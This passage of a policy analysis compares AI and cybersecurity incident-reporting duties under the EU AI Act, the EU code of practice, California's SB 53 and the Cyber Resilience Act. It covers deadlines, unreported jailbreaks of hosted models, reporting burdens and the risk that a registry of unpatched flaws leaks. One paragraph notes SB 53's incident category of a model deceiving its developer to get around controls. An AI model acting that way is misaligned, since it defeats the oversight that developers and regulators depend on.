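| Rule | Event | Latest time for the first report |
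|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| Code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of practice | A serious security breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Code of practice | A death | 10 days |
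| Code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Article 73, the code and SB 53 all allow a developer to report an incident before it knows all the facts. Article 73 permits an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. Under the code, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

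Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it would have little effect before those dates. The postponement doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

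California's SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the EU's code of practice does. If someone steals a model's weights, a developer following the code has five days to report it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under SB 53, the theft counts only if it results in death or injury. SB 53 requires no harm for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

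### Flaws that trigger no report

Researchers can find very serious flaws without triggering any of these duties. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the Copilot flaw, and Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 involved a hosted model and no known injury or attack. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI probably would not have triggered a duty to report either.

Waiting for evidence of attacks is practical because it greatly reduces the number of reports. Germany's federal cybersecurity office counts about 160 new vulnerabilities a day, according to ZDFheute's *BSI-Lagebericht sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI*. If attackers exploit about 1.3% of them, as in VulnCheck's data, a duty limited to exploited flaws would cover about two a day. A duty to report all 160 could give the authorities the same trouble that curl's maintainers had.

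The drawback is that the authorities hear only after attacks have begun. ZDFheute quotes Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, as saying that defenders had an average of 61 days to close a known flaw before attackers used it in 2024, but only eight in the second quarter of 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty makes no use of those eight days. (VulnCheck's median of 80 days suggests that such figures depend heavily on the method.)

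The EU addresses this gap through voluntary reporting. Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national team or ENISA, and doing so creates no new obligations for the finder. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. But the platform didn't accept voluntary reports when it opened, and the teams may handle mandatory reports first. Someone who finds an urgent flaw should therefore also contact the developer.

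### Thin reports and late warnings

Short deadlines can take engineers away from the repair. Jones argues in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the people who write the 24-hour notice are often those trying to fix the flaw. Jones works for Tanium, which sells tools for managing computers, but the point is plausible for a company with five engineers. ENISA has limited this burden by requiring only five fields in the early warning, two of which just identify the report's type and stage. Deciding whether an attack is real will usually take much longer than filling in the form.

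Companies also have reason to report too much. Mondaq advises them to report when in doubt, and under the Act a report does not in itself increase a company's liability, while missing a real attack may lead to a fine. National teams will probably receive some false alarms as a result, which is acceptable if they respond only with steps that take little effort, such as searching logs or asking questions.

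A short report to the authorities does little for a hospital that runs the affected agent, so the Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. It sets no deadline in hours for this, so a company could warn ENISA on Friday and its customers the following Wednesday. If the company is too slow, the national team may inform users itself. The Commission's guidance allows companies to withhold technical details that would help attackers, which is sensible as long as they still tell customers what to switch off.

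Other developers whose products have the same flaw may wait even longer to learn of it. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the public European vulnerability database only once a fix or workaround exists and the manufacturer agrees. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The summaries may help legislators, but a developer whose model has the same flaw needs the warning within days.

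### A store of unpatched flaws

The EU platform collects reports of actively exploited flaws, which often have no patch. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls such a registry a powerful tool for defence and "an extraordinary target". A report on a product sold in all 27 EU countries can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each of these 28 recipients had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 2.8%, compared with 0.2% if only ENISA and the team that first received it had it. A break-in at the platform could expose every open report.

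The Commission mainly replies that national teams can't protect people from attacks they don't know about. In its view, restrictions on how reports are handled usually keep the risk acceptable, and delays should be exceptional. A team may stop sending reports to a counterpart that has been hacked or can't keep them confidential, and may stop using the platform if someone has broken into it. ENISA must also limit information about unpatched flaws to those who need it.

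This answer is fairly strong for flaws that attackers already know about, since those flaws are no longer fully secret. It also helps that the early warnings contain little detail, because a thief would learn that a product has an exploited flaw but perhaps not where it is. The 72-hour notifications would do more harm if stolen, so companies should leave working exploits out of them.

Governments might also use the reports for their own hacking. More than 50 security specialists warned of this in an open letter in October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, and asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks. Articles 14 to 17 of the final Act, which govern the reports, contain no such ban and nothing like CISA's exemption from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

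ENISA's access provides some protection because a national team usually can't keep a report to itself. One of the three exceptions applies when the manufacturer says sharing would harm the essential interests of the country concerned. ENISA then receives only general information about the product and the exploit until the team shares the rest. If ENISA sees a risk to the wider EU market, it must recommend that the team share the full report, but it can't force the team to.

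Even then, the manufacturer knows about the flaw and must inform affected users. A government that kept the report to itself could probably use the flaw only until customers installed the fix. That might take days for a hosted service but months for an agent that people have to update themselves.
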